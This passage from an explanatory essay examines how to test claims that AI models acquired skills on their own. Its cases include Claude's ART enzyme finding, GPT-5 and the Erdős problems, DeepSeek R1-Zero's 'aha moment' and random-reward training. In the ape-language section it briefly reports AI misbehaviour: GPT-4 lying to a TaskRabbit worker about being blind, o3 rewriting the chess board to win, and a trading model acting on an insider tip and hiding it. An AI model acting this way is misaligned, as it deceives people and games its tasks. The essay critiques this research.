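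Published work on the same model makes the withdrawal plausible. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, found that Claude 3 Opus translated better than other language models, and that the quality of its translations depended remarkably little on how much data exists for a language. They also found signs that the model had seen FLORES-200, a public translation test, during training, so they built new tests. These confirmed that it translated well into English from languages with little data. The scarcity of Circassian text was therefore not a good reason to assume that Claude 3 Opus knew no Circassian.

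A user can supply a lot of information after the first prompt. Someone who knows the right answer may reply "are you sure?" to every wrong answer and stop at the first right one. If a question has four possible answers, a model that guesses without repeating itself will be right by the fourth attempt. The full conversation is therefore much better evidence than a screenshot of its last page.

### Tools and collaborators

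On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". The system includes a long row of repeated DNA sequences, similar to the repeats that led biologists to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

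*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents, each a copy of Claude working on part of the job, examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed an odd pattern in the raw DNA, recognised that it resembled a CRISPR array, measured the gaps between the repeats, and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.

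Biologists had already identified the enzyme in a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. The claimed discovery was the arrangement around it, which Anthropic named ART. In its first experiments, the company found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows the system's function, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic described the human contribution as the initial instructions and the laboratory work. The instructions were short, but they contained expertise. People decided that reverse transcriptases were worth searching and set up 950 agents to do it. A biologist who asks Claude for a discovery in a single conversation shouldn't expect the same result.

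Four days after the announcement, The New York Times reported a more serious objection, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the same report, he says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He also says the group used the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says the AI found by itself.

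Mestre had used Anthropic's models constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that later versions had been trained on this material. After the announcement, he began winding down his projects with Claude and said he would switch to other models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

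The two accounts may both be true, since Mestre could have found the system first without publishing it. An earlier discovery in Copenhagen also does not show that Claude copied it. Both groups say they used the same public data, so they could have found the same real pattern independently. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned a team at Stanford University that had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups were evidently searching in the same area.

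The match is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Mestre's drafts reached the model. Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out the two most direct routes, but outsiders can't verify it. With Mestre's permission, Anthropic could search its training data for distinctive sentences from the drafts. It could also publish the record of the agent that noticed the repeats. If the record shows that the agent counted repeats in raw DNA before it mentioned any idea found only in the drafts, the case for an independent discovery would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because something in a model's training can draw it towards a pattern without the model mentioning that influence.

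Even a clean result would support only part of what a casual reader might infer from the word "autonomously". In the same announcement, Anthropic described one team working on everything "from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab". The company had therefore deliberately trained Claude in the subject, so ART is not an example of a skill that appeared without that training.

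### Whether the answer was already public

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps track of them on a website. In October 2025 three people connected with work on GPT-5 posted about these problems, and the claim grew with each post. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order:

- On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the model "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339, with the word in quotation marks, by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.
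- The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open", and significant partial progress on eleven others.
- Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post.

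Weil was right that GPT-5 found solutions, since a solution can be found in existing literature, but he was wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved". He turned Sellke's phrase "listed as open", which describes the problems' status on a website, into a claim that nobody had solved them. The Decoder observed that his wording made it sound as though GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. A reader who traced the claim back to Bubeck's post would have found the correct explanation in its first sentence, several days before the correction.

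The person who maintains the list of unsolved problems is usually the best person to ask about a claim like this one. It also helps to search the literature under several names, because another field may use different terms for the same problem. If the model had access to the web, the log of its searches will often show whether it found the answer there. Repeating the question with web access turned off shows whether the model needed it. But a model that still succeeds may be recalling a paper from its training rather than working out the answer.

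Finding these papers was useful and difficult. The solution to problem 339 had been in print for two decades without the person who keeps the list knowing about it. Bubeck's modest claim therefore described a real skill, which people dismissed when they mocked the whole episode.

The episode is also a bad guide to what later models can do. Anthropic wrote in a later article, *Claude accelerates protein design*, that Erdős problems that had stood for decades were "falling at a rate of several a month". The company has an interest in saying so, and each solution needs the same check of the literature. But by then, the conclusion from Weil's mistake that language models only look up old proofs would have been badly out of date.

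### Fresh items

A fresh item is a test question that could not have been in the model's training data or in anything it can look up. The safest way to get one is to write it after the developer has finished collecting data and keep it private until the test. Changing an existing task can also work, as when Goworek and colleagues turned *Breakout* upside down for GPT-6 Astra. Small changes, such as new names or numbers in a familiar puzzle, are less reliable because a model may reuse the original puzzle's solution.

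New items may be harder than old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old answers. Giving both sets to people, or to a model that cannot have seen either, can test this. If they score 70 percent on both, the two sets are about equally hard, and a model that drops from 90 to 60 percent probably relied on memory. The margin of error also grows as the number of questions falls. For a score of 50 percent, it is about 10 points either way on 100 questions and about 18 on 30.

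A test of Claude's knowledge of proteins shows how this works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Some general-purpose models had become good at protein tasks, but it was unclear whether they had learned from sequence databases or only from writing about proteins. A model could have learned the sequences of famous proteins from either source, because articles print them. So Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid.

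The latest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, could predict it, and none of the other companies' models could. Tu then shuffled the amino acids within each protein, which changes their order but not how many there are of each. A model that relied only on those counts would have done equally well after the shuffle. The Claude models could no longer make the predictions, so they had been using the order. Fable 5.2 also beat every open protein-specialist model in the test.

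The Claude models might still have memorised the sequences. In an update of 18 November, Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen tested the models on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training cutoff. They chose proteins with no close known relatives, meaning that no earlier sequence matched them at half or more of the positions. The models could still predict them, so they must have learned general patterns in protein sequences.

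Tu concludes that Anthropic trained these models on large numbers of protein sequences. The models do better on larger families of proteins, as specialised protein models do, and they succeed even on families that no paper discusses. This is a single researcher's blog post, and Tu infers the training data from the models' behaviour, but the controls are good and the explanation is plausible. The post doesn't establish that the model behind the ART search had the same training, since that model may have been an earlier one.

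A test on fresh items shows whether a model can go beyond the particular answers it has seen. In this case, success on the test is part of the evidence that the model did train on relevant material. A student who solves an unfamiliar equation in an exam has not memorised the solution, but has very probably had algebra lessons.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Scientists have made these mistakes before. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. Scheming means that an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. Most of their criticisms of the scheming research also apply to the claims in this section.

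Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as proof that she could combine words to describe something new, but she could also have been naming the water and then the bird. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have needed to record how often Washoe combined signs in ways that made no sense. Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers instead noted the most impressive feats and never estimated how often such combinations would occur by chance.

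Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that the chimpanzee he had named Nim Chimpsky would one day interpret for other apes in the jungle. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. When he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them requests for an orange, in no grammatical order. The recordings fitted a simpler explanation, that Nim had learned that making a lot of signs eventually brought food. After Terrace published his results, funding for the field collapsed.

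Summerfield and colleagues identify similar problems in AI research. The best-known example is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, or that a researcher browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the conversation, so nobody can tell what other hints the model received.

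Summerfield and colleagues also object to generous interpretation. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted rewriting the position on the board as a "hack". OpenAI's o3 attempted this in 74 percent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may simply be bad. Readers can be just as generous with claims about skills, for example by supplying the insight that would make a model's vague answer correct.

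The comparison with apes has limits. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI capabilities are growing fast, unlike those of apes, and that a study that waits for every possible control could be out of date before it appears. They also note that an AI system was the first non-human to master natural language, so scepticism about a dramatic claim can be wrong. But good controls are much easier to run with a model. Terrace could not erase Nim's memory and repeat a session without the trainers' cues, whereas anyone with access to a model can run the same prompt 100 times, with and without a hint, in an afternoon.

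### When one success is enough

Researchers who publish a single example sometimes defend it as an existence proof, meaning that it shows the behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study in which a model managing a share portfolio acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Its researchers wrote that they were not drawing conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice, and treated the example "as an existence proof". Summerfield and colleagues answer that one observation may reflect random variation. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of such calls will show which.

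The reply is strong when the claim concerns a tendency, such as cheating. It is weaker for skills, because some feats are nearly impossible to perform by accident. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options shows very little, since a guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. But if a system produces a long proof of a difficult theorem and a reliable program has checked every step, that one proof is enough to show that the system can produce such a proof, even if it failed 1,000 times before.

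The strength of a demonstration depends on the chance that at least one attempt would succeed by luck, counting the attempts that nobody reported. If a guess has one chance in a million of being right, 1,000 attempts will produce a lucky success about 0.1 percent of the time, and a million attempts about 63 percent. A network with random weights would have practically no chance of playing *Breakout* well, even over many attempts, so one working network was good evidence that Astra could write one.

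Someone other than the model should also verify that the result is correct, and the model must have produced the answer itself rather than taken it from the prompt, a person or a publication. GPT-5's solutions to the Erdős problems were correct, but they don't show that it could prove the theorems, because other people had already proved them.

An existence proof also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, which matters more for some uses than for others. A doctor can't rely on a model that reads one scan in 20 correctly, but a program that breaks into one computer in 20 may be good enough for a hacker, because failed attempts take little effort and a success is easy to recognise. A single verified success at a dangerous skill can therefore justify precautions before anyone has measured the success rate.

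An existence proof also cannot establish where a skill came from. Anthropic's laboratory results are evidence that the ART repeats are real and produce RNA, but the results would be the same whether Claude had noticed the pattern unaided or had trained on Mestre's drafts.

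## Checking what later training stages contributed

A count of relevant pretraining text can miss the part of training that produced a skill. For example, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, pretraining for its reasoning model R1 used 14.8 trillion tokens. In post-training, DeepSeek had the model imitate about 800,000 example answers, averaging 5,355 tokens each. These answers came to about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.03 percent of the pretraining total, but they included some 395,000 worked answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek then trained six smaller open models on the same examples, and they became better at reasoning than the versions their own developers had tuned.

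Besides example answers, a skill may come from reinforcement-learning tasks or from text written by AI models. Most of DeepSeek's 800,000 answers came from an earlier stage of R1 itself, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. To find out what the later stages contributed, one can make three checks:

1. *Test the base model.* If it already has the skill, post-training did not create it.
2. *List the post-training tasks the developer has disclosed.* Look for the skill itself and for its components. Practice at repairing faulty programs, for example, is also practice at finding faults.
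3. *Compare success over one attempt with success over many.* A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will usually appear unable to solve it in a single test.

Outsiders can test base models only when developers release them, as DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have done. Even then, the result depends heavily on the prompt. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math on five sets of mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

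| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's instructions to reason first and then answer | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Alibaba's own instructions | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the smaller model. With a suitable set of practice questions, it reached about 40 percent whichever instructions they used. The apparent gain from training was 32 points if the starting point was measured with DeepSeek's instructions, and 7 if it was measured with the question alone. The best approach is therefore to try several prompts and compare the trained model's score with the base model's highest score.

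### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025 DeepSeek introduced R1 and an experimental model, R1-Zero. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without using any example answers after pretraining, and called this "pure" reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. While solving one equation, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a clear sign of the model's "self-evolution" and wrote that it had not explicitly taught the model how to reason.

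For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, training reinforces whatever those four have in common, which may include checking the result. If none is correct, all 16 get the same score for accuracy, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the question. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

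Reinforcement learning turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero and raised its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain. DeepSeek had removed about six million mathematical texts from the training data because they shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test. It concedes that this does not catch paraphrases, and the 2024 AIME took place before the data's cutoff in July of that year. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff.

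The evidence that reflection first arose in this training is much weaker. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's answers and found that they became five to seven times as common. Longer answers contain more of almost every word, so part of the increase may only reflect length. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and reports that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The sudden change that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment" therefore came at about the time its engineers changed the training.

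Liu and colleagues tested whether the base model already behaved this way. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, using DeepSeek's instructions. They counted reflections by keyword search and by having a language model judge the answers, and cross-checked the two. The base model produced a fair number of reflections. In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced reflections.

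R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. But Liu and colleagues found that answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. A model can write "let me check" and then repeat its mistake. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of similar training on other open models, therefore used GPT-4o to look for specific behaviour, such as whether a model identified an error and changed its method, and compared the results with keyword counts.

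The answers may also have grown longer because of the training formula rather than deeper thought. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual formula for this kind of training divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets ten times the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed the division in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy was maintained. Nobody has repeated this at the scale of R1-Zero, so it is unclear how much the formula contributed to the growth in that model's answers.

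### What DeepSeek later disclosed

At first, outsiders knew little about the data behind the result. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an independent study of the models' reasoning, described R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning data as coming "from unknown sources". DeepSeek later published an expanded version of its paper with two important disclosures.

DeepSeek states that it pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. However, it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The answers probably came from OpenAI's earlier chatbots, because the data's cutoff was two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. They therefore do not show that R1-Zero copied its reflections from OpenAI's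 reasoning models.

In the same passage, DeepSeek writes that the data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that the base model was therefore trained on "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to DeepSeek, this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. This explanation is more modest than "self-evolution" and fits the evidence better.

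The other disclosure is a list of about 80,000 reinforcement-learning tasks, made up of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The list may be incomplete for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek reports 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each and 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Even so, the list shows that at least one training stage targeted mathematics and programming.

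DeepSeek says the training data contained material relevant to reflection, and the base model's behaviour makes it very likely that the data included examples of people or chatbots correcting themselves. Probably nobody included those examples on purpose. It is also fair to say that no training stage aimed at reflection in particular, since DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the right format, although the instructions did tell the model to think before answering. DeepSeek writes that it skipped the example answers because it expected free exploration to produce new kinds of reasoning, so it had hoped for the general result and was not surprised by it.

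### One attempt against many

The base-model test does not show whether R1-Zero could solve problems that its base model could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this question with smaller open models, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

To estimate it reliably, they generated *n* answers to each problem, counted the number *c* that were correct, and calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* of them would include a correct one:

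pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. For example, if 4 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1.6 percent and pass@16 is about 23 percent.

In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones. These are the percentages solved:

| Stage | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Practice problems, 1 attempt | Practice problems, 256 attempts |
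|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

Training nearly tripled the score on new problems when the model had one attempt at each, but with 256 attempts the untrained model solved about 43 more. Training had made the model much more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, and less likely to find some rare ones. The last 300 training steps added 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the new ones, so by then the model was mostly learning things specific to the practice problems.

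The pattern also held for other sizes of Qwen2.5, for Meta's Llama 3.1, and for programming and visual reasoning tasks. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not give models fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

Their stronger claim, that training reduces the range of problems a model can solve, depends on how long the training lasts. They compared six training algorithms on the 821 new problems. With 256 attempts, three of the resulting models scored slightly below the base model and three slightly above it. On an easier set of 500 problems, all six were slightly above. There is therefore better evidence that short training adds little to the range than that it always narrows the range.

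A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed. To check for lucky guesses, they read the solutions to the AIME questions that a model answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, they found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of six such questions, and the trained model to four of six. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25.

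One solution that they print as an example of the base model's good reasoning is less convincing than it looks. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain objects. Solving it correctly involves subtracting 905 from 2,024, which leaves 1,119. The model wrote both numbers 100 too low, as 805 and 1,924, so the mistakes cancelled out and it still reached the right answer, 73. This may be a coincidence, but the competition took place before Alibaba released the model, so the model may have seen the answer in training and, in effect, worked towards it.

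Programming gives better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. Among about 50 programming problems, Yue and colleagues list 23 that the model could solve before reinforcement learning and 20 that it could solve afterwards, including only one that it couldn't solve before. The starting model had already been through some post-training, so the result isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning and is weak evidence about the base model.

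Training on another model's answers had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's worked solutions. The trained model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had, so R1's solutions had given it methods that the base model could not have found in the same number of attempts. When a small model shows a surprising skill, it is therefore worth checking whether its developer trained it on a larger model's output.

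These results may not extend to every model, because scale and the choice of problems may both matter. Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps, and they leave open whether longer training could take a model beyond its base. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that this kind of training can go "beyond the base model". A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could plausibly work because a model that has become reliable on easier problems may start to solve some harder ones, and so earn rewards that the base model would never have earned.

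Reinforcement learning that raises a model's success rate from 0.1 to 50 percent makes a real contribution, even if the model could already produce every solution, because few users could pick out one correct answer among 1,000.

### Qwen and the random rewards

If reinforcement learning taught a model mathematics, one would expect it to need correct rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math and similar models became substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three rewards of this kind:

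- *Random:* each answer has a 50 percent chance of earning a point, whatever it says.
- *Inverted:* wrong answers earn a point and correct ones earn nothing.
- *Majority-incorrect:* an answer earns a point if it matches the wrong answer that the model gives most often.

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, so a model that improves under them must have had the knowledge already, and the training must have changed how readily the model used it. A developer who saw only the rising score could easily have concluded that the model was teaching itself to reason.

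*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes such unreliable results to contamination of Qwen's training data with the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* takes a similar view and traces the improvement to particular layers of the network, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to recall. Its analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. This criterion is weak on its own, because a problem the model had really learned to solve would also meet it.

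Liu and colleagues give a separate reason to suspect Qwen's pretraining. When given questions without instructions, the Qwen2.5 models answered every one, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base rarely answered. Alibaba had included question-and-answer data from a chat model in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained on each question joined to its answer, which would make it resemble a post-trained model. The label "base model" can therefore be misleading, though this doesn't show that the test problems were in the data.

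*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the whole explanation. It used practice problems from datasets that are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and considers its data clean for that reason. It attributes the effect of random rewards to the training procedure, which limits how far each step can change the model. The paper argues that under random rewards, this limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. A model that already favours correct answers might score higher if its answers became less varied. This explanation is reasonable, but a list of sources is weak evidence that a model has not seen particular problems, because copies circulate on the web.

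Both explanations can be partly right. To separate them, one can test the same models on newly written problems. If random rewards raise the score only on old tests, the model was probably recalling answers. If the score also rises on new problems, contamination cannot be the main cause. Either way, the model did not learn mathematics from the random rewards.

These findings also affect other research, because most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, and a result obtained only with Qwen may reflect something unusual in Qwen's data. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It gained very little from reinforcement learning at first, but much more after additional pretraining on mathematical text.

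### Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software with little human help. Because of these skills, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive use. The company said the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in the model.

That claim about the cause suggests that Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, but it does not rule out training on computer security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, turned it into a claim about the training tasks. It reported that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks" and that the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A reader would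 conclude that a check of the training tasks would find none about security.

Anthropic has not published such a list. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model lists the same general types of source as the later card for Claude Mythos 5, including private and synthetic data. It adds that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant that follows Anthropic's stated values. This description names no specific tasks, so the absence of security tasks is not evidence of whether the model was trained on them. Coding is also absent, although training in coding is part of the usual explanation for the skills.

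Coding tasks and security tasks are also hard to separate. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning data for R1 included 8,000 problems that required finding and repairing a fault in a real program. Many security flaws are ordinary programming faults that an attacker can use. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on similar problems, which would be normal for a model sold to programmers, the model had practised a large part of the skill through coding tasks. Anthropic's explanation, "general improvements", could then be much more accurate than the newsletter's "no security-related tasks", because it would include this practice and the newsletter's version would exclude it.

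The five readings of "not trained to do it" give the following results:

| Reading | Security skills of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| No relevant material | Almost certainly false: the public web contains a great deal about software flaws |
| No examples of the task | Almost certainly false: public reports of flaws often include the faulty code and the repair |
| No examples included on purpose | Unknown: Anthropic does not describe its private and synthetic data in enough detail |
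| No training stage aimed at the skill | Possible, and closest to what Anthropic claimed, but outsiders cannot check it |
| No one predicted it | Doubtful for the skill itself, unknown for the size of the improvement |

The last verdict is based on the record of earlier models. On CyberGym, which tests how well AI systems can exploit flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 percent, according to the newsletter. Anyone who had followed these scores should have expected the next model to be better at security. The system card calls the improvement "a striking leap", which suggests its size was unusual, but this phrase doesn't compare the improvement with a forecast.

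Anthropic could test its own explanation because, according to the system card, it saves versions of a model at various points in training. It could give the same security tasks to the base model and to the versions saved before and after each later stage, with many attempts at each task. The explanation would be largely right if the base model already succeeded occasionally and the success rate rose during training on ordinary programming, but wrong if the rate rose mainly during a stage that contained security exercises.

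## Experiments that show whether the data produced the skill

If Anthropic tested its saved versions of Mythos Preview, it could find the stage of training at which the security skills appeared, but not the material that produced them. Material produced a skill if the same model, trained in the same way but without that material, would have lacked the skill. Searching a dataset can't establish this, because a search only shows whether the material was there.

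Relevant text in the training data shows that the model could have learned the skill from it. But the model may have had enough other material to learn the skill anyway, as when the 8-billion-parameter copy of PaLM kept most of its ability to translate after researchers removed the translations from its data. The model may also have made little use of the text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports that two models' training data contained solutions to steps of arithmetic problems, but the documents containing them were not among those that most affected the models' answers.

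Failing to find relevant text is just as inconclusive. When Ruis and colleagues asked a model factual questions in English, some of the documents that most influenced its answers contained the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English search would have missed it. A model could also have taken the method from the prompt, a tool or text about a similar task. Showing that a model taught itself a skill requires an experiment that rules out these explanations.

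### Removing the material and retraining

The most direct experiment is to train two models that differ only in whether their data contained the relevant material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model ignorant of a hazardous area of biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

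A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The models trained on the filtered data made slightly more than one pass through it, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

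The standard test in this area can overstate what a model knows. It has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

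On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, so a general decline in ability does not explain their scores. This is strong evidence that the knowledge came from the removed documents. The filtered models could still read about biology and use what they read, since they answered questions about the subject when the prompt included a summary of a paper that contained the answer.

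O'Brien and colleagues also compared the filtered models with a model that had trained on all the data and then had the knowledge suppressed by post-training. A little further training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored much of the suppressed knowledge, but the filtered models still lacked it. As in the Qwen experiment with random rewards, a skill that appears after a little unrelated training was probably already in the model.

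The main weakness of this design is that nobody can define exactly which material is relevant. In the last part of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a milder filter, in which a second program reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. The strict filter had therefore probably removed a lot of harmless science as well. If a skill disappears after filtering, something in the removed text mattered, but it may not be the material the researchers meant to remove. If the skill survives, the filter may have missed some of that material.

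A model trained with the material and one trained without it may also differ by chance. Zhao and colleagues found that the random starting point alone can determine whether a small model masters a task. Researchers should therefore train each version several times.

A real effect on a test score can still be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on papers that another AI model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test.

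Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, but each version of the data needs its own training run. Training a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' on as much text as GPT-6 Astra was trained on would take at least 18 times the computation they used, and Astra is presumably far larger than their model. A developer could run the experiment on smaller versions of the model instead, but the PaLM ablations suggest that the result may not carry over to the full model.

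### Choosing a skill the data cannot contain

Researchers can avoid retraining a model by testing a skill that its training data almost certainly lacks. *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) reported that language models could translate between English and Kalamang, a recently documented language of Indonesia, after they were given a grammar of Kalamang. Models seemed able to learn a language from a linguist's description of it.

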